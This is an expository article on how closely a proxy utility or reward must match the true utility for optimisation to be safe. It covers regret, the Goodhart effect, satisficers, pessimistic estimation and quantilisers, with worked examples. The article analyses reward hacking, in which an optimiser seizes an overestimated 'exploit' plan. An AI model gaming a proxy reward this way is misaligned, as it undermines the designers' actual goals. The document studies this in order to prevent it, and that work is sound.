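# How closely a proxy utility must match the true utility to be safe to optimise

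## True utility, proxy utility and regret

Designers of AI systems can rarely write down exactly what they want, so they give the system something close to it, such as a score, a reward signal or a model trained on people's ratings. The *true utility*, U, is the function that scores outcomes or plans by what the designers actually want. The *proxy utility*, V, is the function that the system receives or learns, and optimises in place of U. How much true utility is lost depends on how hard the system optimises V and on how well V approximates U, which can be defined in many ways.

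Economists call this problem Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once somebody makes it a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) illustrates it with exams. Students who know more usually pass more exams, so exam results track knowledge. But if the incentive to pass is strong enough, some students will cheat, which raises their scores without increasing their knowledge. The *Goodhart effect* is the resulting rise and then fall in true utility as an agent optimises V harder.

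Learning the objective from data does not remove the gap between the proxy and the true utility. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how developers of current language models train on a proxy reward, which they build from human annotations, labels from other AI systems, or programs that check the output. A *reward model* is a reward function learned from such judgements. Each of these sources can diverge from what the developers care about.

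The question of what counts as a good enough proxy appeared as "utility approximation" in agilecaveman's *Exploring Notions of "Utility Approximation" and testing quantilizers*, a link post dated 17 June 2016 on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI alignment research. Quantilisers are agents that choose at random from the best-scoring fraction of ordinary plans instead of taking the single best-scoring one. Later papers mostly call much the same problem by other names, such as reward misspecification and reward hacking.

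### Utility functions

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and a higher number means a better outcome. When an act can lead to several outcomes, decision theorists compare acts by expected utility, which weights the utility of each outcome by its probability:

$$EU(A) = \sum_{o} P_A(o)\,U(o)$$

Here $P_A(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent performs act $A$.

Arbital's *Utility function*, an encyclopedia entry, uses an agent that assigns 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate. This agent prefers a certain vanilla (5) to a coin flip between chocolate and nothing (expected utility 4). It prefers a 70% chance of chocolate (5.6) to the certain vanilla. Now multiply all three utilities by 2, or add 5 to each, and the agent makes the same choices as before. The reason takes one line. Replace $U$ by $xU + y$, with $x$ positive. Because probabilities add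 up to 1, the expected utility of every act becomes

$$\sum_{o} P_A(o)\,\bigl(x\,U(o) + y\bigr) = x\,EU(A) + y,$$

and the act that had the highest value still has it. The numbers 5 and 8 therefore mean nothing alone. What carries meaning is the relative size of the gaps: the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from nothing to vanilla.

Ranking outcomes in the same order as the true utility U guarantees that a proxy V will lead to the right choice only if the agent always knows what its acts will lead to. Otherwise, a designer who checks only the order can miss a fault in the proxy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has an example in which somebody decides whether to take an umbrella on a walk when the chance of rain is 60%. Let U be 10 for walking dry and unencumbered, 5 for walking dry with an umbrella, and 0 for getting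 wet. Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 4. Let V rank the same three outcomes in the same order with the numbers 8, 4 and 2. By V, taking the umbrella is worth 4 and leaving it 4.4, so a walker who maximises V leaves it at home.

All of this assumes that a true utility exists. The forum post *What are we assuming about utility functions?* separates several claims that people often conflate. One is that utility functions are often a useful model of human preferences. Another, much stronger, is that a person with enough time and resources to reflect would converge on a particular utility function. Commenters object that real preferences are inconsistent and that there may be no principled way to make them consistent. Most of the mathematical work on proxies sets this dispute aside and treats U as fixed but unavailable. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*,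 Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) are unusually explicit in assuming that designers could in principle specify their own preferences given enough time, and are uncertain about them only because they have not yet done that work. If that assumption is wrong, the theorems remain valid, but it becomes unclear what they are about.

### Why numerical distance misleads

An obvious way to ask whether V approximates U is to subtract one from the other. The usual version is the $L_2$ distance: square the difference at each plan, add up the squares and take the square root. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, a paper on comparing reward functions, dispose of this idea in a footnote with two counterexamples. With three plans they look like this:

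- Far apart, same ranking: U = (0, 1, 2) and V = (0, 1000, 2000). The distance is about 2,234.
- Close together, opposite ranking: U = (0, 0.001, 0.002) and V = (0, −0.001, −0.002). The distance is about 0.0045.

In the far-apart pair, V is 1,000 times U, so an agent that maximises V makes every choice, including every gamble, as the designers would like. In the close pair, V is U with the sign flipped, so the agent picks the worst of the three plans.

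Both functions in the close pair are tiny. U varies by only 0.002 between its best and worst plans, so a disagreement of 0.0045 is more than twice that range. A distance between utilities is informative only relative to the range of U. One can either fix that range in advance or use a distance that ignores scale and added constants, as Skalse and colleagues do.

### A running example

Suppose an agent can choose from 1,000 plans. The *reference distribution*, which represents ordinary and safe behaviour, gives each plan the same probability.

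| Kind of plan | Number of plans | True utility U | Proxy utility V | Overestimate, V − U |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 900 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 99 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Exploit | 1 | −10 | 2 | 12 |

V is exactly right on 999 of 1,000 plans. A test that compared the two scores on 50 different plans drawn at random would find no error 95% of the time. But the one plan where V is wrong is also the plan where V is highest, so an agent that fully maximises V chooses that plan.

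*Regret* measures the damage. It is the true utility of the best available choice minus the true utility of the choice the agent made:

$$\text{regret} = \max_{p}\, U(p) - U(\hat{p}),$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the plan the agent chose. Here that is 1 − (−10) = 11, the largest regret possible, because the agent has landed on the worst plan available. An agent that ignored V and drew a plan from the reference distribution would get 0.089 on average, for a regret of 0.911. In this case the designers would have done far better with no optimisation at all.

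The figures above are artificial, but *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with the same structure. A language model has three possible outputs, with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02 and true values 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy mixes true value with a spurious score that is very high for the rare output, giving proxy values of 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Before optimisation, the model averages a true value of 0.743. A full maximiser of the proxy always produces the rare output and gets 0.4, again the worst available. The rare output leads by only 0.02 on the proxy scale, while the exploit in the table above leads by a whole unit. The result is the same because a maximiser chooses the top-ranked plan however small its lead.

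Regret measures the gap to the best case, but an agent can fall well short of the best case without doing any harm. Marklund and colleagues build their paper around this criticism. If doing nothing in the running example is worth 0, an agent that picks an ordinary plan has regret 1 and harms nobody. An agent that picks the exploit has regret 11 and makes things 10 units worse than if its designers had left it switched off. A regret of 1 doesn't show on its own whether the agent caused harm.

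Skalse and colleagues divide regret by the full range of U, which makes figures from different problems comparable. This does not help here, because an ordinary plan's normalised regret depends on whether the exploit is in the table. With the exploit included, the range is 11 and the plan has a normalised regret of 1/11, or about 0.09. Removing the exploit shrinks the range to 1 and raises the same plan's normalised regret to 1.

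Marklund and colleagues propose measuring against two other values. The *baseline value*, B, is the true utility the designers would get with no agent deployed. The *orthogonal value*, O, is the true utility of a course of events that has nothing to do with human preferences; formally, it is independent of those preferences and has the simplest possible description. Performance is catastrophic to degree $d$, somewhere between 0 and 1, if its true utility is at most

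$$d\,O + (1-d)\,B.$$

A robot that knocks over a vase lowers the value slightly below B but nowhere near O. In the worked example, a 48-by-48 grid in which human activity has already moved things towards a good square and continues to do so, B is about 7.8 and O is 0. Roughly 4.1 of the 7.8 comes from the good starting position and 3.7 from continued improvement. An agent that brought the value down to 3.9 would have undone half of what people had achieved or were about to achieve. The definition is meaningful only when B exceeds O, and what counts as the simplest description depends on the choice of programming language. Still, it gives a threshold for danger, which regret does not. Most results on proxy objectives use regret, but a large regret bound need not mean danger.

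### Two kinds of bounded agent

So far the agent has maximised V perfectly, but real agents do not. A *bounded agent* falls short of the maximum of V because its search is limited or because somebody designed it to stop early. These two causes have quite different consequences.

Take limited search. The agent wants the plan with the highest V but finds only one within some margin η of it:

$$V(\hat{p}) \ge \max_{p}\, V(p) - \eta.$$

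Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, call the corresponding shortfall in machine learning the optimisation error. They argue that it is never zero in practice, because computing power is finite. They separate it from the error that comes from learning on a finite sample of data, which they point out changes the objective itself. In the terms used here, that second error is part of the gap between U and V and does not weaken the search.

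A limited search offers no guarantee in the running example. For any η below 1, only the exploit is close enough to the top. At η = 1 the 99 good plans qualify as well, but so does the exploit, and the worst-case regret stays at 11 however large η gets. What a weak search can do is help on average. Suppose the agent draws some number of different plans at random, looks at their V scores and takes the best:

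| Plans examined | Chance of finding the exploit | Expected true utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.54 |
| 21 | 2.1% | 0.66 |
| 100 | 10% | −0.10 |
| 1,000 | 100% | −10 |

This is a small example of the Goodhart effect. A few draws are usually enough to find a good plan, and the exploit rarely appears among them. Further draws add little benefit and raise the chance of disaster. An agent that examines 83 or more plans does worse than one that picks at random. The number of plans examined is one measure of *optimisation pressure*, which is how far the agent has moved from ordinary behaviour towards the maximum of V.

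The peak at 21 plans depends on the exploit being worth −10. If the exploit were worth −100 and V were unchanged, it would be best to examine only one plan, and nobody could tell the two cases apart by looking at V. Maier and colleagues conclude that the turning point cannot be located in advance, and they call for a limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose systems. Their conclusion is probably too strong as a general statement, since Karwowski and colleagues derive an early-stopping rule for sequential tasks that provably avoids the fall. But any such rule needs outside information about how far U may lie from V.

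An agent can also be bounded by design. The standard example is a *satisficer*, which takes the first option whose score exceeds some threshold. In the running example, a satisficer that goes through the plans in random order with a threshold of 0.5 stops at a good plan 99 times in 100 and at the exploit once, for an expected true utility of 0.89. With a threshold of 1.5, it rejects every good plan and stops only at the exploit. The design can therefore help a great deal or not at all, depending on a threshold that somebody has to choose without seeing U.

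More computing power shrinks η, and with it any protection that came from weak search. A designed limit lasts as long as the designers keep it in place, but they may not want to. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that the safety gained from satisficers and quantilisers won't justify the lost performance, because they restrict planning across the board. Early stopping in training is slightly harder to classify, since developers do it on purpose but Maier and colleagues count it as optimisation error.

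The term "bounded optimality" sounds similar but refers to something else. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* uses it to describe an agent that runs the best program for pursuing V that its limited hardware allows. Bounded optimality in this sense does not make V safer to pursue.

### Tasks that unfold over time

A plan in the running example is a single choice. Most of the literature deals with agents that act step by step, and the standard model for this is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. Formally it is a list,

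$$(S, A, \tau, \rho_0, R, \gamma),$$

made up of a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a transition function $\tau$ that gives the probability of each next state once the agent has acted, a distribution $\rho_0$ over starting states, a reward function $R$ and a discount factor $\gamma$. An MDP is a board game with dice: the present position and the present move settle the odds of what comes next, and the earlier history makes no further difference.

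A *policy*, $\pi(a \mid s)$, is a rule that gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$. It covers every state in the task, including those the agent never reaches.

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward counts.

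A *reward function* is a utility given out step by step, and its discounted sum, the return, plays the part that U or V played above. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, write the expected return of a policy as

$$J(\pi, R) = (1-\gamma)\,\bigl(\bar{r}_0 + \gamma\,\bar{r}_1 + \gamma^2\,\bar{r}_2 + \cdots\bigr),$$

where $\bar{r}_t$ is the reward that the policy earns on average at step $t$.

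With a true reward $R_U$ and a proxy reward $R_V$, regret is again the highest value of $J(\pi, R_U)$ that any policy reaches, minus the value for the policy the agent follows. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) bounds this regret for a policy that is optimal for $R_V$, in terms of a distance between the two rewards.

Many of the proofs rest on one more object, the *occupancy measure*:

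$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, P(s_t = s,\ a_t = a \mid \pi).$$

It records how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there, with later steps discounted. Picture a robot that starts in a hallway, walks into the kitchen on its first move and stays there. At $\gamma$ = 0.9 its occupancy is 0.1 for the hallway and 0.9 for the kitchen. If the hallway pays 0 and the kitchen pays 1 per step, its return is 0.9, which is just the average reward weighted by occupancy. That holds in general:

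$$J(\pi, R) = \sum_{s,a} \mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

This turns a question about long sequences of events into a question about weighted averages, which are much easier to prove results about. Papers differ on whether to include the factor $1-\gamma$. Laidlaw and colleagues include it, which makes the occupancies add up to 1, like probabilities. Karwowski and colleagues leave it out, so at $\gamma = 0.9$ their occupancies add up to 10. Both conventions rank policies the same way, but a regret figure from one paper can be ten times the corresponding figure from the other.

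The running example can be written as an MDP with one state, 1,000 actions and $\gamma$ = 0, so the occupancy measure is the probability of each plan. Laidlaw and colleagues observe that the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback has the same one-step form, with the whole reply as a single action.

### How far behaviour has moved

Several proposals for safe optimisation limit how far the agent may depart from ordinary behaviour, which requires a measure of departure. Let Q be the reference distribution and P the distribution of the agent's own behaviour. When Q comes from a policy, that policy is the *base policy*. The two common measures are the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence and the chi-squared divergence:

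$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \log\frac{P_i}{Q_i} \qquad\qquad \chi^2(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i \frac{(P_i - Q_i)^2}{Q_i}$$

KL divergence is the average of log(P/Q) over plans drawn from P, the agent's distribution. Chi-squared divergence squares the change in each plan's probability, divides it by the plan's probability under Q, and sums the results, so a shift towards a rare plan adds far more to the total than an equal shift towards a common one. Both are zero when P equals Q, and both are infinite if the agent might choose a plan that has zero probability under Q.

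Here are four ways of behaving in the running example, with natural logarithms:

| Behaviour | Expected true utility | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Draws from the reference distribution | 0.09 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks evenly among the 99 good plans | 1 | 2.31 | 9.1 |
| Draws from the reference half the time, takes the exploit otherwise | −4.96 | 2.76 | 249.75 |
| Always takes the exploit | −10 | 6.91 | 999 |

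The two middle rows show one agent that does as well as any agent can and another that does very badly. Their KL divergences from ordinary behaviour are similar, at 2.31 and 2.76, but their chi-squared divergences differ by a factor of 27. Laidlaw and colleagues explain that as the ratio of P to Q grows at some plan, the KL penalty there rises with the logarithm of that ratio, while the chi-squared penalty rises with the ratio itself.

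An inequality ties the two measures together. As *Two-Moment Inequalities for Rényi Entropy and Mutual Information* (2017) sets it out,

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) \le \log\bigl(1 + \chi^2(P \,\|\, Q)\bigr).$$

A cap on chi-squared divergence therefore also caps KL divergence, but the reverse isn't true. If the exploit were one plan in a million, and the agent took it 5% of the time and otherwise behaved normally, the KL divergence would be only about 0.49, while the chi-squared divergence would be about 2,500.

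## An error limit that holds for every plan

The strictest simple way to say that V approximates U is to set one limit on the error and require it everywhere. V is within ε of U if

$$|U(p) - V(p)| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every plan } p.$$

"Every plan" includes plans that nobody has tried and plans that only a very capable agent would think of. This is a strong requirement, but the guarantee that follows does not depend on how the agent searches or how common any plan is.

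### The 2ε bound

Let $p^*$ be the plan with the highest true utility and $\hat{p}$ the plan the agent chooses. The agent may be bounded, so that $\hat{p}$ scores within η of the highest V. Then

$$
\begin{aligned}
U(\hat{p}) &\ge V(\hat{p}) - \varepsilon && \text{(V is at most ε too high at } \hat{p}) \\
&\ge V(p^*) - \eta - \varepsilon && (\hat{p} \text{ scores within η of every other plan}) \\
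&\ge U(p^*) - \varepsilon - \eta - \varepsilon && \text{(V is at most ε too low at } p^*)
\end{aligned}
$$

Rearranging gives a regret of at most 2ε + η, or 2ε for an agent that fully maximises V. The ε counts twice because V can be up to ε too low at the best plan and up to ε too high at a worse one.

No general bound on regret can be tighter than 2ε. Suppose plan A has true utility 1, plan B has true utility 0, and V scores both at 0.5. Then ε is 0.5, and an agent that breaks the tie in favour of B has regret 1, exactly 2ε. Regret can also come close to 2ε without a tie. If V scores B at 0.501 instead, the agent has to choose B, and its regret is still 1, while 2ε is 1.002.

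Small errors often cause no loss of true utility. Suppose V in the running example were within 0.4 of U on all 1,000 plans, including the exploit. Good plans would score at least 0.6 on V, ordinary plans at most 0.4 and the exploit at most −9.6, so a maximiser would always pick a good plan. In general, the maximiser picks a plan with the best true utility if ε is less than half the gap between the best true utility and the next best.

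The actual V in that example is wrong by 12 at the exploit, so ε is 12 and the bound is 24. True utility varies by only 11, so a bound of 24 excludes no possible outcome. Subtracting 6 from every V score leaves the agent's choices unchanged, but the errors now run from −6 to 6, which halves ε and lowers the bound to 12. Similarly, *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026), a paper on learning rewards from human judgements, compares the learned reward with the true one only after a transformation that preserves the differences between actions in the same situation. Only those differences affect which action scores highest.

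### Errors that add up over time

Now take a sequential task in which the proxy reward is within ε of the true reward for every state and action. The discount weights 1, γ, γ², … add up to 1/(1 − γ), so for any policy the two discounted totals differ by at most ε/(1 − γ). Treating each policy as a plan and applying the bound above gives

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

*Model approximation* (2024), a chapter of lecture notes on Markov decision processes, includes this bound as a special case. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 200ε.

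The factor of 100 comes only from adding up the rewards of many steps. Under the convention that multiplies returns by 1 − γ, the bound is 2ε again.

There is real amplification when the error lies in the agent's estimates of long-run value. Many agents learn a *value function*, which estimates the total future reward from each state, and then take whichever action looks best one step ahead. In the early 1990s, researchers were replacing exact tables of these values with approximations such as neural networks, and it was unclear whether small errors could make performance arbitrarily bad. Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, showed that they cannot, slightly tightening an earlier result by Bertsekas. If the value estimates are within ε of the optimal values in every state, the loss L in the worst state satisfies

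$$L \le 2\gamma\varepsilon + \gamma L, \qquad \text{so} \qquad L \le \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

A misjudged action loses up to 2γε and takes the agent to another state, where it can misjudge again. At γ = 0.99, the limit on the total loss is 198ε. Here ε is already on the scale of total reward, so changing the convention does not remove the factor.

The same framework covers two other kinds of error. *Upper bounds on policy loss*, from the same lecture notes, shows that an agent which falls short of the best-looking action by up to η at each step loses at most a further η/(1 − γ), the sequential version of the η above. An agent can also be wrong about how the world responds to its actions. In one version of the bound in *Model approximation*, errors in the transition probabilities carry a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99, so a wrong model of the world can do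 much more damage than a reward error of similar size.

Singh and Yee also warn against reading a small loss as near success. Suppose the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 50 steps away, with γ = 0.9. At the start, the goal is worth $0.9^{50}$, or about 0.005. If a proxy mistakenly gives a reward of 0.0006 for every step spent standing still, then standing still forever is worth 0.006 under the proxy, and the agent never sets off. Its regret is only about 0.005, even though it has failed completely at the task.

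### Why overestimates are worse

The 2ε bound treats errors in both directions alike. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, prove a sharper bound that does not:

$$\text{regret} \le \min_{p}\,\bigl(U(p^*) - V(p)\bigr) + \max_{p}\,\bigl(V(p) - U(p)\bigr).$$

The proof takes a few lines. For any plan $p$, add and subtract V at $p$ and at the chosen plan:

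$$U(p^*) - U(\hat{p}) = \bigl[U(p^*) - V(p)\bigr] + \bigl[V(p) - V(\hat{p})\bigr] + \bigl[V(\hat{p}) - U(\hat{p})\bigr].$$

The middle bracket is zero or negative, because $\hat{p}$ has the highest V. The last bracket is the overestimate at the chosen plan, which cannot exceed the largest overestimate anywhere. Since this holds for every $p$, we may pick the $p$ that makes the first bracket smallest. (For a bounded agent the middle bracket is at most η, so η is added to the bound.)

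The first bracket is smallest at the plan with the highest V, so the first term is the highest U minus the highest V. In the running example, that is 1 − 2 = −1. The largest overestimate is 12, so the bound is −1 + 12 = 11, which equals the regret. The two are equal whenever the agent chooses the most overestimated plan.

The first term is small if V scores even one good plan accurately, so underestimates do harm only if V underrates all the good plans. The second term is small only if V overrates no plan by much. Suppose we correct V's score for the exploit and instead underrate 98 of the 99 good plans by 12 points each. The agent picks the one good plan that is still scored accurately, and its regret is zero. The single overestimate of 12 at the exploit caused a regret of 11, but the 2ε bound is 24 in both cases.

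Buckman and colleagues show how this arises from ordinary data, without anyone designing a bad proxy. An agent has 1,000 actions that each pay 0 or 1. The first pays 1 with probability 0.99, and every other action pays 1 with probability 0.01. The agent has a record of 10,000 tries of the first action and one try of each of the others. About ten of the others will have paid out on their only try, so their average is 1, while the first action's average is about 0.99. If the agent picks the action with the highest average, it will almost certainly pick one of these. Its regret is then 0.98, about as bad as possible, even though the record contains ample data on the best action. The one-sided bound gives 0.99 − 1 + 0.99 = 0.98, which is again exact.

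This is an instance of the optimiser's curse, in which choosing the option with the highest estimate tends to select one whose estimate is too high. The problem gets worse with more options, and sequential tasks have enormous numbers of policies. One of the paper's experiments uses an 8-by-8 grid with four moves per square, which allows 4⁶⁴ deterministic policies, or about 3 × 10³⁸. Its largest dataset had 200,000 recorded moves. Buckman and colleagues argue that most real tasks similarly have few good policies, a huge number of bad ones and data on hardly any of them. An agent that takes its estimates at face value will probably overestimate several policies badly and choose one of those.

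### Pessimistic choice

If overestimates cause most of the harm, it makes sense to score uncertain plans low. In the 1,000-action example, the agent can replace each average with a lower confidence limit. If Hoeffding's inequality is used to set limits that hold for all 1,000 actions at once with 95% confidence, the limit is 0.023 below an average of 10,000 tries and 2.3 below the result of a single try. The first action then scores about 0.967 and every other action scores below zero, so the agent picks the right one.

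For sequential tasks, Buckman and colleagues introduce a setting α between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the uncertainty the agent subtracts. Write $e(\pi)$ for an upper limit on the error in policy π's estimated value, and $J(\pi)$ for its true value. With high probability,

$$\text{regret} \le \min_{\pi}\bigl(J(\pi^*) - J(\pi) + (1+\alpha)\,e(\pi)\bigr) + (1-\alpha)\,\max_{\pi}\, e(\pi).$$

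At α = 0 the agent ignores uncertainty, and the second term requires good data on every policy. At α = 1 the second term disappears, and it is enough to have plenty of data on one good policy. But the first term grows, so the best α is usually between 0 and 1.

Subtracting the same amount from every plan's score does not help. In the running example, subtracting 12 removes all overestimation, but it also lowers the highest V from 2 to −10, so the bound is 1 + 10 + 0 = 11, the same as before. To be useful, pessimism has to penalise doubtful plans more than the rest. Here a penalty of just over 1 on the exploit alone would be enough, but applying it requires knowing which plan is the exploit.

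The experiments broadly support the theory. On the grid, the pessimistic agent that measured its own uncertainty did best of the four methods. Buckman and colleagues also tested neural networks on four simplified Atari games. Non-pessimistic agents, which took their estimates at face value, did well on varied data but badly on data from a near-optimal player, because an expert's record contains little information about what happens after a bad move. The pessimistic agents avoided this failure. In the game Freeway, however, they barely improved on copying the recorded behaviour, while the non-pessimistic agents came close to optimal play on some of the mixed data. These results are averages of only three runs. The neural-network experiments also used a cruder penalty, on any departure from the recorded behaviour, because in 2020 nobody knew how to compute a valid uncertainty limit for a neural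 network.

*Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the idea to language models trained directly on people's choices between pairs of replies. Its method trains several models, derives an estimate of the true reward from each, and optimises the lowest estimate. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) builds the asymmetry into a repair method called PBRR, which assumes that a hand-written proxy is either right or too generous. That assumption may not be critical. In one test, the proxy penalised visits to three of nine tomato squares in a small grid world, although visiting them increased the true reward. PBRR still did better than rival repair methods.

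All of this pessimism works by detecting that the agent lacks information. Buckman and colleagues assume that the recorded rewards are the true ones, so an estimate is wrong only because there is too little data. But if human raters looked at the exploit in the running example many times and gave it a 2 every time, there would be plenty of data, and even the lowest estimate from several models trained on those ratings would be 2. I expect pessimism to help a lot with gaps in the data and very little with mistakes that the raters share.

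### When the true preferences are only roughly consistent

The bounds so far take U as given, but many people doubt that human preferences are consistent enough for a utility function to exist. Chambers and Echenique (2026) give a partial answer in *Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*. They show that if somebody almost obeys the axioms of expected utility, their choices lie close to those of somebody who obeys them exactly, with an error limit that holds everywhere.

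Chambers and Echenique begin with lotteries over a finite set of prizes. A lottery's value is the chance α of the best prize (with the worst prize otherwise) that the person likes exactly as much as the lottery. An expected-utility maximiser who values two lotteries at 0.4 and 0.8 must value a coin flip between them at 0.6. Chambers and Echenique allow the person's value for this or any other mixture to differ from the expected-utility value by less than ε. An experimenter can measure ε by asking people which gambles they find equally good.

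If the person's preferences are also complete, transitive and continuous, and meet two mild conditions on the best and worst prizes, there are two utility functions, $u$ and $\ell$. The first describes the person's actual choices and the second is a true expected-utility function. For any lottery $q$ with more than one possible prize,

$$|u(q) - \ell(q)| < (k-1)\,\varepsilon,$$

where $k$ is the number of prizes that $q$ can yield. The reason for $k-1$ is that a lottery over $k$ prizes takes $k-1$ successive two-way mixtures to build, and each can add an error of up to ε. With four prizes and ε = 0.02, the two functions are never more than 0.06 apart. Treating $u$ as U and $\ell$ as V, the 2ε bound says that an agent which maximises $\ell$ loses at most 0.12 by the person's own standards.

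A distance between utilities, such as 0.12, is meaningful only on a fixed scale. Chambers and Echenique require the utilities to run from exactly 0 to 1 and to agree on every prize received for certain.

The Allais paradox, a well-known violation of expected utility, motivates the result. Most people prefer \$3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of \$4,000, but prefer a 20% chance of \$4,000 to a 25% chance of \$3,000. The second pair is the first with every chance of winning cut to a quarter, so the switch is inconsistent with expected utility. Under a standard psychological model of such choices, raising the 25% to 27% removes the conflict. The violation is therefore only about 0.02, at least for these four gambles.

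A version of the approximation that starts from the more familiar independence axiom gives a weaker bound of ε times the square of the number of prizes, or 0.32 in the four-prize case. The stronger bound also grows with the number of prizes. With 1,000 prizes and ε = 0.001, it allows a gap of up to 0.999, nearly the whole scale.

It also fails for some people who are cautious about unknown odds. Suppose someone thinks the probability of rain is between 40% and 60%, and values every bet at its worst case. A bet that pays \$100 if it rains is worth \$40 to them, and so is a bet that pays \$100 if it doesn't. Half of each bet together pays \$50 whatever happens, so it is worth \$50, which is \$10 more than the average of the two values. This gap grows in proportion to the stakes, so no fixed limit covers all bets. The pessimistic agents above similarly act as if the worst plausible case were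 true.

The theorem measures the distance between $u$ and $\ell$, but it doesn't settle which of them should be $U$. If people would reject their Allais-style choices on reflection, the simpler $\ell$ may be closer to what they want than $u$ is.

### Who can check every plan?

The main objection to this approach is that nobody can establish ε for a realistic proxy. If the exploit's true utility were −1,000 instead of −10, V would stay the same, but ε would rise from 12 to 1,002. Any finite ε is a claim about plans that nobody has examined, and real proxies can be wrong by any amount in rare states.

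Singh and Yee face a milder form of this problem, since their ε depends on optimal values that the agent does not know. They avoid it by computing a limit from how much the value estimates change in one round of updating, which works because the agent can observe the rewards. Designers who lack U cannot compute a comparable limit. Control theorists who study costs with no upper limit sometimes divide the error in each state by a weight that can grow in extreme states. This makes the condition easier to satisfy, but it loosens the guarantee by the same weight in extreme states, where people most need it. Other proposals replace the limit with an average error over ordinary plans or a correlation between U and V.

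The strict notion is still useful when designers can make the set of plans small, because the bound only has to hold for plans the agent can choose. Suppose the designers in the running example draw 50 plans at random, assess each one properly, correct V where it is wrong, and let the agent choose only from those. Then ε is zero for every plan the agent can choose, and the chance that the 50 include at least one good plan is 99.5%. The drawbacks are that assessing every plan takes a lot of work and that, in long sequential tasks, a list of 50 audited policies might contain none worth following.

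Setting $p = p^*$ in the proof of the one-sided bound shows that regret is at most the underestimate at the best plan plus the overestimate at the chosen plan. This suggests an easier check. The designers don't know the best plan, but the agent can show them the chosen one before it acts. In the running example, they would find that the plan to which V assigns 2 has a true utility of −10. They would reject it and ask for another, and the next proposal would be a good one. This check requires people who can judge a plan correctly before anyone carries it out, which is harder when the agent is more capable than they are.

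## A small average error over ordinary plans

Nobody can check V on every plan, but people know a good deal about ordinary plans because they carry them out all the time. A weaker notion of approximation asks only that V's overestimates be small on average under the reference distribution Q:

$$\sum_p Q(p)\,\max\bigl(V(p)-U(p),\,0\bigr) \le k.$$

In the running example, V exceeds the true utility on only one plan in 1,000, the exploit, where it is 12 too high. The average overestimate is therefore 0.012, but an error limit that covers every plan must be at least 12.

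A small average error helps only if the agent, unlike a maximiser, cannot concentrate on rare plans. Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed such an agent, the quantiliser, in 2015. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a post announcing the work, presents the quantiliser as a formal version of satisficing.

### Drawing from the top fraction

A *q-quantiliser* ranks plans by V, keeps the top fraction q of the reference distribution Q and draws one of the kept plans at random. The fraction is of probability under Q, so a plan that people choose often takes up more of it than one they choose rarely. Each plan p above the cut-off gets probability Q(p)/q, and plans below it get zero. If several plans tie at the cut-off, Taylor's definition orders them arbitrarily, while *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) shares the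 remaining probability among them in proportion to Q. At q = 1 the agent imitates the reference distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the plans that Q includes.

The guarantee follows from one property: no plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under Q. Let c be any cost that is never negative, with average $\bar{c}$ under Q. Then the quantiliser's expected cost is

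$$\sum_p P(p)\,c(p) \;\le\; \sum_p \frac{Q(p)}{q}\,c(p) \;=\; \frac{\bar{c}}{q}.$$

A quantiliser that draws from the top 10% has at most 10 times the expected cost of ordinary behaviour, and one that draws from the top 1% has at most 100 times.

If the cost is the overestimate, the bound becomes a guarantee about true utility:

$$E_P[U] \;\ge\; E_P[V] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

The cost can also be harm, measured against doing nothing. In the running example, the exploit does 10 units of harm, which averages to 0.01 under Q. A quantiliser with q = 0.1 then does at most 0.1 units of harm on average, however badly the designers chose V, though a poor V can make the agent useless.

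### Why no other rule guarantees more

Suppose designers want the same protection, an expected cost of at most 1/q times the average under Q, and know only that the cost is never negative. The agent must then give each plan p a probability of at most Q(p)/q. If it gave some plan more, the whole cost might lie on that plan, and the expected cost would exceed the limit. A quantiliser achieves the highest expected V within this cap, because it gives the best-scoring plan its full allowance, then the next, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

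In the running example, a limited search that takes the best of 10 different random plans has the same cost guarantee as a quantiliser with q = 0.1, because it can't choose any plan more than 1% of the time, which is 10 times the plan's ordinary probability. But about 35% of the time, all 10 draws are ordinary plans, so the search's expected V is 0.66, compared with 1.01 for the quantiliser.

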